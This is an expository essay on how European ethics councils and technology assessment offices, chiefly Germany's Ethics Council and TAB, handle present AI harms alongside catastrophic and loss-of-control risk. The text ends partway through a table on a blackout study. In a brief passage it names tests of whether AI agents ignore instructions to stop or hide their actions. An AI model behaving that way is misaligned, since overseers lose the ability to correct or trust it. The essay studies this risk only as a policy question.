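# European ethics councils and technology assessment offices as shared venues for AI harms and catastrophic AI risk

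## The two kinds of AI concern and the European bodies that receive both

Ethics councils and technology assessment offices are public bodies that advise governments, parliaments and citizens on new technologies. The oldest in Europe date from the 1980s, and they had long worked on subjects such as genetics, nuclear power, data protection and biosecurity before they took up artificial intelligence. The same body may therefore receive questions about both a welfare agency's scoring software and AI systems that people might one day be unable to switch off. In the United States and Britain, largely separate groups of researchers and campaigners have worked on these two concerns, and they have at times treated each other as opponents. It is an open question whether the European bodies address both concerns or quietly neglect one. Most of the evidence comes from Germany, the Netherlands and the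 Nordic countries.

Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, manipulation and the loss of human skills. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting social collapse. It could come from people who misuse AI to kill on a large scale, or from loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose behaviour they reject. Existential risk, the extreme case, is the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control. The AI ethics camp works mainly on present harms and injustice, while the AI safety camp works mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Older writing calls the two concerns "near-term" and "long-term", but these labels no longer fit well because many researchers now expect very advanced systems within years.

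*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety camp to philosophers of existential risk such as Nick Bostrom, and the ethics camp to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When a system goes wrong, a safety researcher tends to look for a goal that its designers specified badly, while an ethics researcher tends to look at the institutions that built and used it and at the old inequalities in its data.

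### The spring of 2023

The quarrel reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization". The ethics camp could have made many of the same demands, which included new regulators, audits, watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm.

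The ethics camp did not welcome the letter. Its first note cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of ever larger language models, and the paper's listed authors published a reply on 31 March. Roberto Simanowski's essay *Narrative der Weltbeglückung* (Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, 2023) summarizes their argument that talk of a coming power struggle between humans and AI distracts from problems that political and economic power already causes. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper did not mean its authors endorsed the whole letter.

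Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a University of Connecticut computer scientist whose work the letter also cited, fits neither camp. She too objected to the letter, but her argument was that AI already in use could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change. AI, she told Reuters, "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". If she is right, some present uses of AI are a source of catastrophic risk, and a body that divides its work between present and future AI will misclassify them.

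On 30 May 2023 the safety camp tried again, with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The centre also said in the press release that it was crucial to address the harms people already felt, but the signed statement did not include this point.

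Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, collected the objections to both texts. Some critics thought the risks too speculative, or the warnings a form of advertising for AI. Mark Riedl argued that research money and attention are limited, so a focus on extinction implies that other harms do not matter. Joanna Bryson suspected an attempt to slow or divert the European Union's AI Act, which was then still being negotiated. Better evidence about AI could settle a dispute over probability, but not Bryson's charge, which concerns motives. Riedl's argument depends on whether attention to one concern reduces attention to the other. That may vary with the institution, since a standing council can take up bias one year and biosecurity the next, while a newspaper has only one front page to fill.

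Research publications show the same divide more clearly. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-author links were between people in the same camp. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two camps. Yet just over half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both fields, so the camps seem to be divided more by who works with whom than by what people read or write about.

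Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score papers from both fields for how far each engaged with the other side and how far it joined the two sets of ideas. They sorted the results into four modes:

- radical confrontation, in which one side tries to discredit the other (32 papers)
- disengagement (95.4% of the total of 3,555)
- compartmentalised coexistence, in which the sides share venues but talk past each other (72 papers)
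- critical bridging, in which they map their differences and look for joint work (59 papers)

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper counts as disengaged if it simply doesn't mention the other field, and a narrow technical paper may have no reason to mention it. The large figure is therefore good evidence of silence but weak evidence of hostility, which appeared in fewer than one paper in a hundred.

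### Proposals for ending the dispute

Attempts to reconcile the two sides began before the letters. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the split a mistake. They argued that the policies and working relationships people build now will shape what happens when AI is far more capable, so anyone worried about the distant future has reason to care about current policy. They also argued that people who work on privacy or bias could benefit from the other side's experience in forecasting and contingency planning.

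Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, wanted to drop the two labels because each combines four things that can vary independently: the capabilities of the AI system, how far ahead its impacts lie, how certain they are, and how extreme. Separating these makes it easier to see problems that the labels hide, such as an algorithm in use today that entrenches an injustice for generations. It also makes it easier to see when an argument doesn't address the view it is meant to rebut. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey of experts to show that superhuman AI was not close, but Bostrom's argument never assumed that it was.

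In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) looked for policies that both sides could support without trying to resolve their disagreement. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on why. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Their best-known precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For AI, they proposed rules on military uses and disinformation, among other things. People worried about surveillance companies and people worried about a future regime permanently locking in its values can both support limits on opaque tools of manipulation.

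Members of advisory bodies have to sign a common text, so both the proposal and the weaknesses that Stix and Maas concede matter to these bodies. Such an agreement can break when the technology changes, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also end a discussion that would have led to a better policy. The parties may also settle on a phrase like "responsible development" that commits no one to anything. Stix and Maas regard this as the worst result, because the parties then give up open argument without getting a policy.

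Sætra and Danaher's preferred remedy is a shared method of measuring risk. Risk managers place each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact. In Sætra and Danaher's example, runaway AI has low likelihood and very high impact, while discrimination has extremely high likelihood and lower impact, and an organisation deals with both in proportion. It may treat a risk, transfer it, stop the activity that causes it, or knowingly tolerate it. The placings are only illustrative, and the method's attraction is that critics could dispute them and get an answer. But Sætra and Danaher admit that part of the ethics camp regards measuring risks as itself political, and would not fill in the grid with people whose ideology they consider dangerous.

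Most of these proposals are for researchers to read each other's work, define their terms or choose joint projects. Stix and Maas hope to influence legislators, and Sætra and Danaher discuss companies and regulation, but none of the proposals examines a standing public body whose remit already covers both concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explicitly leave it to sociologists and anthropologists to bridge the communities.

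### Ethics councils and technology assessment offices

Such bodies were at work during the quarrel. The German Ethics Council published a long opinion on AI on 20 March 2023, two days before the pause letter. An ethics council is a standing expert advisory body, set up by law or decree, that publishes opinions on the ethics of science, medicine and technology. Technology assessment (TA) studies a technology's likely effects to inform a parliament or the public before a decision is made. Governments also appoint special commissions, which resemble ethics councils but dissolve after reporting.

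An ethics council usually advises the government, and often parliament as well, and speaks to the public in its own name, while a TA office works for parliament. The *Organisational rules* of the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network require a full member to serve a parliament and to have its own budget and secretariat. A full member may be a committee of members of parliament, a unit in the parliamentary administration or an independent institute.

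Ethics councils and TA offices also differ in who does the work and what they produce. Council members are typically philosophers, lawyers, doctors, scientists and theologians who serve part-time for a fixed term, supported by a small secretariat. They issue opinions, which are reasoned judgements about what is right, with recommendations and sometimes a dissent. TA offices rely on professional analysts, either their own or from institutes they hire, who write studies of effects and options and tend to leave the choice to politicians. Some offices also organise public debate. *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad* describes expert analysis and public deliberation as the two impulses behind TA from its beginnings. Ethics councils are therefore more likely to say that a use of AI is wrong, and TA offices to describe its probable effects.

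TA began in Washington, where Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies. The office produced about 750 assessments and other papers before Congress ended its work in 1995 during a drive to shrink government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). France founded its parliamentary office, OPECST, by a law of 8 July 1983. The American example set off a debate in Germany as early as 1972, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, but the Bundestag's office, TAB, opened only in 1990. Denmark set up a temporary Board of Technology in 1986, replaced it with a permanent one under an act of 1995, and abolished the public body in 2012, when a non-profit foundation took over the name, according to EPTA. In 1990 six institutions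 formed the EPTA network: the French, German and Danish bodies, the Dutch Rathenau Institute, Britain's POST and the European Parliament's STOA, according to *Cross-European Technology Assessment*. By 2012 EPTA had 14 full members and four associates.

### A hypothesis and four tests

The argument for the European arrangement starts with a single mandate, under which one body covers all kinds of technology risk. Its members consider both present harms and catastrophic risk, using concepts they already share from earlier work on embryos or reactors. Because they write one report, they must decide how the concerns relate. Governments and journalists then receive a joint account, researchers from both sides have a common place to go, and fewer rival camps form.

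Each step in this argument could fail. A body with a broad mandate may get only narrow questions. Concepts developed for the treatment of patients may fit discrimination well but loss of control badly. One report can contain two unrelated chapters. The last step is the weakest, since camps may form more because of money, employers and the nearness of large AI companies than because of advisory bodies. Britain fits the argument poorly, because it has had a parliamentary TA office since before EPTA existed and still became a home of the dispute. Continental Europe also has partisans, such as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, for which Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argued against "longtermist abstractions" in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Even if the debate were quiet, that alone would not prove that a shared venue was the cause.

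It is easier to establish what happens inside the bodies, and four tests break that down:

1. Does the body admit both present harms and catastrophic risk to its agenda?
2. Does it assess them by shared criteria, so that a reader can see why one weighs more than the other?
3. Do its recommendations reflect both, with measures that someone could carry out?
4. Do people from both camps use the venue, as members, witnesses or readers who act on the results?

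A body that passes all four has integrated the two concerns, which comes close to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging. A body excludes a concern if it never puts it on the agenda or drops it before making recommendations. This need not involve ill will, since a council can overlook catastrophic risk merely because nobody asked about it. In the remaining outcome, the body addresses both concerns without connecting them, which is the institutional version of compartmentalised coexistence. This lets people with incompatible outlooks support the same document. However, a report that covers the concerns in separate chapters can miss problems that belong to both, such as Dori-Hacohen's example of present-day AI in decisions about nuclear war, because the people writing each chapter can leave them to the other.

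## How an AI question gets onto the agenda: mandates, requests and members

The Ethics Council Act of 16 July 2007 determines who may put a subject before the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat). The council's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), contains the full text of the Act.

### The Ethics Council Act

Under section 2, the council follows the ethical, social, scientific, medical and legal questions that arise from research and development, along with the expected consequences for individuals and society. It does so "in particular" in the life sciences and their application to human beings, a wording that leaves room for AI because it doesn't limit the council to those fields. The reference to expected consequences also lets the council consider harms that haven't happened yet. The council has not taken the German word for "expected", *voraussichtlich*, to rule out a catastrophe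 that most experts think unlikely, though a strict reader could. In 2012 the government asked it about biosecurity, and it answered with an opinion on research that could help someone cause a pandemic.

The Deutscher Ethikrat can choose the subject of an opinion itself, or the Bundestag or the federal government can commission one. Researchers, companies and campaign groups have no such right and must persuade one of these three bodies. School pupils, for example, asked the council at a conference in September 2022 to work on the ethics of climate change. Council member Jutta Allmendinger says in its newsletter, *Infobrief* (2026), that this led to the 2024 opinion on climate justice.

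Politicians also make less formal requests. Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, asked the council in late 2020 to take up AI, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024). In October 2025 a later president, Julia Klöckner, wrote to ask for its ethical view of social media and young people. The council's reports describe both as requests rather than formal commissions, but each led to an opinion.

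The council answered the two requests at very different speeds. The AI opinion appeared in March 2023, after more than two years of work. ChatGPT had come out only four months earlier, and the Deutscher Ethikrat (2024) later acknowledged that the opinion dealt mainly with decision-support software, meaning programs that advise a doctor or an official. The council answered Klöckner within eight months by using an accelerated procedure that its rules reserve for urgent occasions. AI changes so fast that members following a slow procedure may finish their work on one kind of system just as the public begins to use another.

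The Act provides for 26 members. They must represent scientific, medical, theological, philosophical, ethical, social, economic and legal concerns, and the council should include different ethical approaches and a range of opinion. The list doesn't include engineering or computer science. The Bundestag proposes half the members and the government the other half, and the president of the Bundestag appoints them for four years, renewable once. Members of a federal or state parliament or government may not serve. Politicians therefore choose the members, but the members are independent once appointed and may pick subjects that no politician wanted.

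Appointments can also fail or be delayed. In June 2024 the Bundestag voted down the candidate of the AfD, a far-right party, and the Deutscher Ethikrat (2024) announced that it would have 25 members instead of 26. The previous term had ended in April, but the government named its candidates only in October, so the new council first met in mid-November, six months late according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Infobrief* (2024). Planned events went ahead during the gap, but nobody could set a new programme. The Austrian commission had been waiting more than a year for its members to be appointed when the German-speaking ethics councils met in Berlin in May 2026, so it could send only the head of its office.

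### Three other routes

The German government used a different procedure for its Data Ethics Commission. It gave sixteen experts one year to answer a list of guiding questions on algorithmic decisions, AI and data. The commission started in September 2018, reported in October 2019 and dissolved. The government got quick answers to the questions it had chosen, but a temporary commission can't return to its subject when the technology changes. The commission's brief concerned the protection of the individual, social cohesion and prosperity, so a member who wanted to discuss loss of control over AI would have had to fit it under one of those aims.

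Committees and parliamentary groups in the Bundestag propose subjects for its technology assessment office, TAB, and the research committee decides which ones TAB will study. A few members, one from each parliamentary group, prepare the decision and by custom look for agreement. A subject therefore needs a politician who wants the answer and colleagues in other parties who will let the study go ahead. This makes it hard to get a study of a danger that worries only specialists, but a study that is approved already has readers in parliament.

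France has split the mandate between two committees. Its bioethics committee, the CCNE, dates from 1983 and is the oldest national body of its kind. In 2019 the prime minister asked it to set up a pilot committee for digital ethics, the CNPEN, which began work that December under the CCNE's supervision. A 2024 decree turned the pilot into a permanent committee. The committee that handles AI therefore doesn't also have to make time for embryo research or assisted dying. But some questions belong to both committees. They wrote a joint opinion on AI in medical diagnosis, and they would need to cooperate again on AI that helps people design pathogens, a question Germany's single council could take up alone.

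Of the three German bodies, only the Ethics Council can choose a subject that no politician has raised, so if catastrophic AI risk is missing from its agenda, a lack of political requests cannot be the only reason.

### What the German council took up from 2023 to 2026

Between January 2023 and December 2026 the council published or worked on six subjects.

| Subject | How it began | Result | Place of AI |
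|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and machines | Request from the Bundestag's president, late 2020 | Opinion, 20 March 2023 | Main subject |
| Climate justice | Work began in late 2022, after the pupils' appeal | Opinion, 13 March 2024 | Not mentioned in the council's summaries |
| Ideas of normality | Working group formed in March 2023 | Discussion paper, 16 October 2024 | Only digital media and body ideals |
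| Long-term care | Members' vote, January 2025 | Hearing on 22 January 2026; opinion in preparation | Not mentioned in the account of the hearing |
| Neurotechnology | Members' vote, January 2025 | Hearings on 18 September 2025 and 19 March 2026; opinion due in 2027 | A driver of the technology |
| Children in the digital world | Request from the Bundestag's president, October 2025 | Ad hoc opinion, 11 June 2026 | One of 13 recommendations |

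None of the six is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the council's own summaries do not mention mass-casualty misuse or loss of control. The closest passage is in the 2023 opinion, where the council recommended that AI not weaken people's options for control and that people prevent the misuse of technology. But that opinion was about AI in medicine, schools, public communication and administration, so "control" there means, for example, that an official can overrule a program's advice.

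The council's public events follow the same pattern. In late 2023 it held a conference on virtual worlds, with much discussion of AI, and an online event on ChatGPT in the classroom that drew more than 1,000 viewers. In June 2024 it held another on AI and political opinion. Its two conferences in 2025 were about solidarity and about science in politics. At the 2026 conference on democracy, participants in one workshop built Lego models of AI's opportunities and risks for democracy.

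After 2023, the council continued to deal with AI as part of other subjects. Klöckner had asked about a ban on social media for young people. The council rejected a blanket ban and widened the question to games, streaming and chatbots. It recommended that youth protection pay more attention to the risks of generative AI for children (recommendation 3) and that children and the democratic process be better protected against manipulation (recommendation 9). At the neurotechnology hearing in March 2026, Ilina Singh of the University of Oxford argued that chatbots could count as neurotechnology in a broad sense, because they deliberately influence how people think and behave. The philosopher Marcello Ienca noted that little is known about the state of military neurotechnology.

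These examples support part of the case for a single mandate. A body that studies brain implants, teenagers and public administration can recognise manipulation in all three, and it can go beyond the question a politician sends. But when the council widened Klöckner's question, it added more products that affect the same children, not more severe kinds of harm. Catastrophic risk from AI had no obvious connection to any subject on the agenda.

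The members had an opportunity to add one in January 2025. At the start of each term they propose subjects for opinions, discuss them and vote. The five proposals that reached the public session on 23 January were:

- long-term care
- pregnancy as a time of growing uncertainty
- neurotechnology
- freedom, responsibility and state regulation
- the limits of life and how people deal with mortality

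The next day the council chose long-term care and neurotechnology. It postponed the proposal on regulation until members had defined it more closely, and set the other two aside for the time being. The regulation proposal could cover the control of AI companies, but the council's description of it starts from public distrust after the pandemic and the complaint that the state regulates too much. Members had discussed the proposals internally in December, so someone may have suggested AI and failed to get it onto the shortlist.

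There are reasonable explanations for the omission: the council had published a long opinion on AI less than two years before, and neurotechnology is closer to the life sciences that the Act emphasises. The mandate itself is a weaker explanation, because the Act did not stop the council from taking up climate change, a global danger whose worst effects lie ahead. In its opinion on climate justice, the Deutscher Ethikrat (2024) asked politicians to give more weight to the interests of young and future people.

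Limited capacity is a stronger explanation. The council had a budget of two million euros in 2025. Its part-time members normally meet once a month, and its office had four research officers, two of them half-time. With these resources, it dealt with six subjects in almost four years.

### Who sits on the council

Since the members choose many of the subjects, their fields matter. In July 2026 the council listed 23 members, including five theologians, four lawyers and three physicians. Some members know AI well, such as Aldo Faisal, who leads the working group on neurotechnology and does research on both AI and the brain. But none is known mainly for work on catastrophic risk from AI.

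Two members with close ties to the subject have left. Armin Grunwald, the long-time head of TAB, departed in February 2025, which ended a personal link between the council and the parliamentary office. The philosopher Judith Simon, whose term ended on 30 June 2026, had led the working group on the 2023 AI opinion and then the work on children in the digital world. She had also sat on the Data Ethics Commission. The council's reliance on her for so much of its AI work suggests that few of its 25 members had much expertise in AI.

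Her seat stayed empty for five months. On 30 November 2026 the Deutscher Ethikrat announced her successor in *Catrin Misselhorn in den Deutschen Ethikrat berufen*. The government nominated Misselhorn, a philosopher at the University of Göttingen who works mainly on AI, robot ethics and machine ethics. Machine ethics is the study of whether machines can make moral decisions and which decisions people should leave to them. The ethics camp has reason to care about this because a machine may judge people unfairly, and the safety camp because people may lose the ability to correct it.

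One appointment will not change the agenda quickly, because the council had already chosen this term's main subjects. But the Act gives a replacement a full four years, so Misselhorn, who joined on 1 December 2026, should still be a member for the council's next round of proposals, probably in late 2028.

People from the safety camp could also take part as witnesses, since the council may invite any expert. One speaker at the March 2026 hearing came from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that also works on advanced AI. She spoke about companies that sell brain devices to consumers.

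### Whether one concern crowds out the other

Critics of the 2023 warnings feared that talk of extinction would distract from the harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about different dangers.

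Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the fear, that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whichever danger is in the news. The experiments were large and assigned headlines at random, so differences between the groups are hard to explain by who was in them.

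The result does not carry over easily to a committee. A survey respondent can express strong concern about both dangers, but a council that gives a working group to one subject has fewer members and less staff time for another. The experiments also measured what people reported after reading a few headlines, not what they would do with a budget or a vote. The participants were not experts who had to defend a choice of subject to colleagues. The experiments therefore leave open whether Mark Riedl's version of the objection, that money and attention are limited, holds for institutions.

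The German record offers some evidence on whether present AI harms crowd out catastrophic risk, though it comes from only one council. The only opinion in these four years with AI as its main subject dealt with present uses rather than catastrophic risk. But in January 2025 the shortlist contained no proposal devoted to AI, whether about discrimination or about loss of control. In a body with a single mandate, an AI question competes with every other subject, and that month the council chose nursing care and brain technology. Persuading the council to care less about biased software would have done little to get loss of control studied.

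An outside request can bypass that competition. Klöckner's letter arrived nine months after the members had voted on their subjects, and the council still took up the request.

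## How technology assessment offices study uncertain futures

In the spring of 2026 the Bundestag's parliamentary groups and specialist committees proposed around 50 TAB studies. On 24 June the research committee approved twelve studies to run until the end of 2027. TAB will cover six further topics in short briefs.

### From request to hearing

Members of parliament preselect the proposals and check whether each one matters factually, politically and socially. TAB's analysts write project plans that turn politicians' topics into questions research can answer, and the committee adopts the plans. The choice of question determines much of what a study can find. For its study of deepfakes, TAB (2026) asked how faked images and voices affect legal certainty, trust and the way people handle information, and which measures could limit misuse without slowing innovation. Analysts could answer these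 questions without considering a deepfake of a president giving an order during a nuclear crisis.

TAB then invites bids for expert reports from outside institutes, and its analysts combine these with their own work. Depending on the subject, they may build scenarios, which are detailed descriptions of possible futures. The finished text goes back to the committee. According to TAB's *Technikfolgen abschätzen für Parlament und Gesellschaft* (2025), the committee must accept a report before it is published, either as a full working report or as a shorter "TA-Kompakt" study. The report also becomes an official Bundestag paper, so members can use it in debates, but acceptance does not commit anyone to the report's proposals.

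A public hearing sometimes follows a study. TAB's best-known study of a catastrophe, on a long power blackout, is dated November 2010. It went before the research committee in April 2011 (TAB 2011), and the hearing took place in May. A six-month delay does little harm to a report on power cuts but more to one on AI. Nine of the twelve studies the committee approved in 2026 use the shorter, quicker format.

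### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the basic difficulty of this work in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they don't yet know its effects. By the time the effects are plain, companies have invested in it, users have formed habits and other systems rely on it, so change is slow and expensive. People can still change most technologies at this stage, but loss of control over AI could leave them with no remedy, since they would by definition be unable to correct the system.

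An office that waits for requests tends to act late. The Bundestag commissioned TAB to study ChatGPT in early 2023, according to *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025). This was fast for a parliament, but the public was already using ChatGPT.

One of TA researchers' two partial answers to uncertainty is to study causes of risk that change more slowly than the products. Eppler and Heil (2025), in *Generative KI für TA*, argue that the risks that come from generative AI's structure remain as the technology develops. If so, a study of that structure should stay useful through several generations of models, but it will be less help with dangers from abilities the models don't have yet.

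Technology assessment offices can also look ahead without waiting for a request. TAB publishes short profiles of new technologies, more than 70 by May 2025, and runs a "resilience radar" that looks for threats to critical infrastructure such as power and water. The profiles start from promising innovations but also cover risks, while the radar starts from hazards. An AI danger therefore fits most clearly into this work if it threatens critical infrastructure.

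### Prediction, scenarios and interpretation

Armin Grunwald, TAB's head and a member of the Ethics Council when it wrote its 2023 opinion, distinguishes three ways of using studies of the future. The choice among them depends on how much the studies agree.

If forecasts converge because scientists understand the causes, a government can treat the result as a prediction and look for the best decision based on it. Grunwald thinks this rarely works for social questions. A forecast about society contains values and guesses as well as knowledge, and people may change their behaviour when they hear it. He compares social forecasting to weather forecasting, which is most reliable in settled weather, when people need it least.

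If studies of the future differ but stay within a plausible range, analysts can write scenarios and look for measures that would work in all of them. Estimates of world energy demand in 2050, for instance, differed by a factor of two to four. That is far too much for a prediction, but researchers could still rule out the extremes and ask which policies made sense across the remaining range.

Sometimes there is no agreed range of plausible futures. In the 2000s, visions of nanotechnology and human enhancement ranged from paradise to apocalypse, and nobody had a good way to rank the arguments. In such cases Grunwald recommends interpreting the visions by asking who produced them, which values and assumptions went into them, and what they reveal about present hopes and fears. This can improve a democratic debate, but a parliament cannot learn from it how probable an event is or what would prevent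 it.

The choice between scenarios and interpretation greatly affects how analysts study superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. An analyst who sees a limited range of plausible futures will ask which precautions would help in most of them, while one who sees no such range will ask why people in Silicon Valley tell stories about superintelligence.

Grunwald took the interpretive approach in a lecture at the Catholic Academy in Bavaria in July 2019. In *Digitale Aufrüstung des Gehirns*, Grunwald (2020) mentions the common worry that digital systems could take control away from people, then turns to his main subject, the people who would welcome a handover to machines. He names Nick Bostrom and the American futurist Ray Kurzweil together as sources of the idea of a "singularity", in which AI takes power and humans become extras. Bostrom is best known for warning against such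 an outcome, but in the lecture Grunwald treats the warning and the hope as parts of one vision.

Grunwald makes four main criticisms of this vision:

- Technical progress has always had unintended effects, so nobody should expect it to bring paradise.
- It is trivial that a machine does some task better than a person, since a spade also digs better than a hand.
- No mysterious force drives technology, because people with interests build it and write every line of code.
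- Algorithms do not think or decide. They run calculations, which people describe in human terms.

These are good arguments against the belief that machines will save humanity, but they do little to answer the fear of losing control. The point about unintended effects supports that fear. Whether operators can stop a program does not depend on whether it "really" decides anything. The claim about code was already a weak guide to machine learning in 2019, because a trained system's behaviour comes largely from data rather than a programmer's instructions. It is weaker still in 2026, when AI systems write much of the code themselves.

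The lecture shows how a warning can go untested without anyone rejecting it. Interpreters can treat the warning as evidence about the people who give it, so nobody has to estimate whether they are right. This can perpetuate itself, because a corridor of plausible futures only appears once researchers start testing the claims. However, the lecture was for a general audience and was not a TAB report, so it doesn't show that TAB would refuse to assess the risk.

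### The "if and then" objection

In *If and Then*, the Darmstadt philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) gave a more direct reason for leaving such warnings aside. He attacks a pattern he found in debates about human enhancement, where a sentence begins with a possibility ("if people could stop ageing") and ends with a demand for action now, losing the "if" along the way. It is reasonable to say that if we could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment is a kind of murder. Without the "if", the argument implies that anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in murder.

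Nordmann has three objections to the pattern. First, it makes a remote possibility look like sober foresight, often by confusing what the laws of nature allow with what engineers can build. Second, it wastes ethical attention, which he considers scarce. While ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts, they neglected deep brain stimulation, which was already changing patients' moods. Third, we cannot intelligibly imagine ourselves as a different kind of being, so we cannot judge whether enhanced people would be better off.

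That last objection does not apply to loss of control, since people can understand a machine that its operators can't switch off without imagining being a different creature. The other two do apply, and Nordmann used AI as an example. Bostrom had argued in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann replied that being unsure whether something is impossible is not enough reason to take it seriously. He compared the argument to creationists' demand that biologists offer absolute proof.

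He accepted global warming as a legitimate concern because people had first convinced themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and because the forecast did not depend on any scientific breakthrough. He was open to thinking about the future, but wanted present evidence for a possible future before ethicists spent their time on it.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered him in 2008. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, set out her argument in steps:

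1. Some speculative possibilities could bring very great harm or benefit.
2. We ought to find out which ones, so that we can avoid the harms and pursue the benefits, and this takes ethical analysis.
3. We therefore ought to give ethical consideration to future possibilities.

Roache argued that low probability alone is not enough reason to dismiss a case. She gave the example of a child trapped in a cave. We send a rescue team even when the child is probably dead, because a life is worth so much. She also cited the lawsuit by plaintiffs who feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

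King and colleagues think her argument would justify too much. Ethicists would have to examine infinitely many unlikely possibilities to find the important ones. They add that the lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs took the danger seriously, not that they were right to. They argue that if a tiny chance of catastrophe justified a ban, we would have to ban the synthesis of new chemicals, since one might destroy the ozone layer.

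But examining a danger is different from banning an activity. A few physicists can check whether a collider could produce a dangerous black hole, while a ban on chemical synthesis would severely damage medicine. The problem of infinite possibilities also seems less serious if offices work in stages, looking briefly at many ideas and closely at a few, as TAB already does with its short profiles and full studies.

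The harder problem is that time spent on a distant scenario is taken from a present one. Nordmann and Rip (2009) made this point in *Mind the gap revisited*, in response to the claim that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. They added that the boldest promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate, since such debate makes the technology look powerful. Critics of the 2023 extinction statement made much the same complaint about AI companies. TA offices are obvious candidates to carry out the "reality checks" on predictions that Nordmann and Rip wanted. The two noted that hardly any institution had a reason to do this work.

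Speculation can also help with present problems. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, a paper mainly about computing, argues that speculation can bring out neglected values, reframe an issue and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. Grunwald takes a position between the two sides, arguing that ethics depends on assumptions about the future, so ethicists have to examine how much knowledge supports each one.

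### Where the line lies in 2026

Nordmann's own standards give a different result today. In 2007 he listed growing "machine agency" among his examples of if-and-then reasoning. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, including software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. TAB's programme for 2026/27 includes a study of the potential and risks of AI agents, so at least this part of the "if" has become an ordinary subject of assessment.

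Nordmann also made room for reasonable extrapolation, and wrote that one sign of it is that the scenario underwrites research that somebody is paying for. AI fits this description well. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build systems more capable than people, and investors finance them on that basis. The vision therefore already affects research and investment, whether or not it comes true.

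Not every warning about superintelligence describes an established risk, but researchers can already test parts of these warnings. They can test whether an agent obeys an instruction to stop, whether it hides what it has done, and how much a model helps someone planning an attack. Whether such failures would grow into a permanent loss of control depends on assumptions about future abilities and how well people respond. Informed researchers disagree on those assumptions, which is a reason to write scenarios. The case for studying superintelligence only for what it reveals about the hopes and fears of people who write about it is much weaker than it was in 2019.

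### The blackout study

Years earlier, TAB had assessed a catastrophe that most people considered unlikely. The research committee commissioned a study of what a long, widespread power cut would do to Germany and how far the country's disaster services could cope. Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2010), in *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies*, assumed an outage of at least two weeks across several federal states. The consultancy that examined transport, finance, telecommunications and prisons for TAB assumed one of about six weeks, according to EBP's *Consequences of a power outage on critical infrastructures*.

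The team listed technical failure, human error, terrorism, a pandemic and extreme weather as possible causes of the blackout, but did not try to settle on one. It assumed that the power was off and worked out what would fail in each sector and when, what reserves existed, and what research or preparation was missing. *Blackout* (Riehm 2015), a talk by one of the report's five authors, lists the sectors, which include telecommunications, transport, water, food, health care and finance. The team then looked at problems common to all the sectors, such as fuel, the law and people's behaviour.

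| Time without power | What happens |
|---|---|
| First minutes and hours | Landlines fail and mobile networks overload. Electric trains stop, with passengers trapped inside. Most petrol stations close. |
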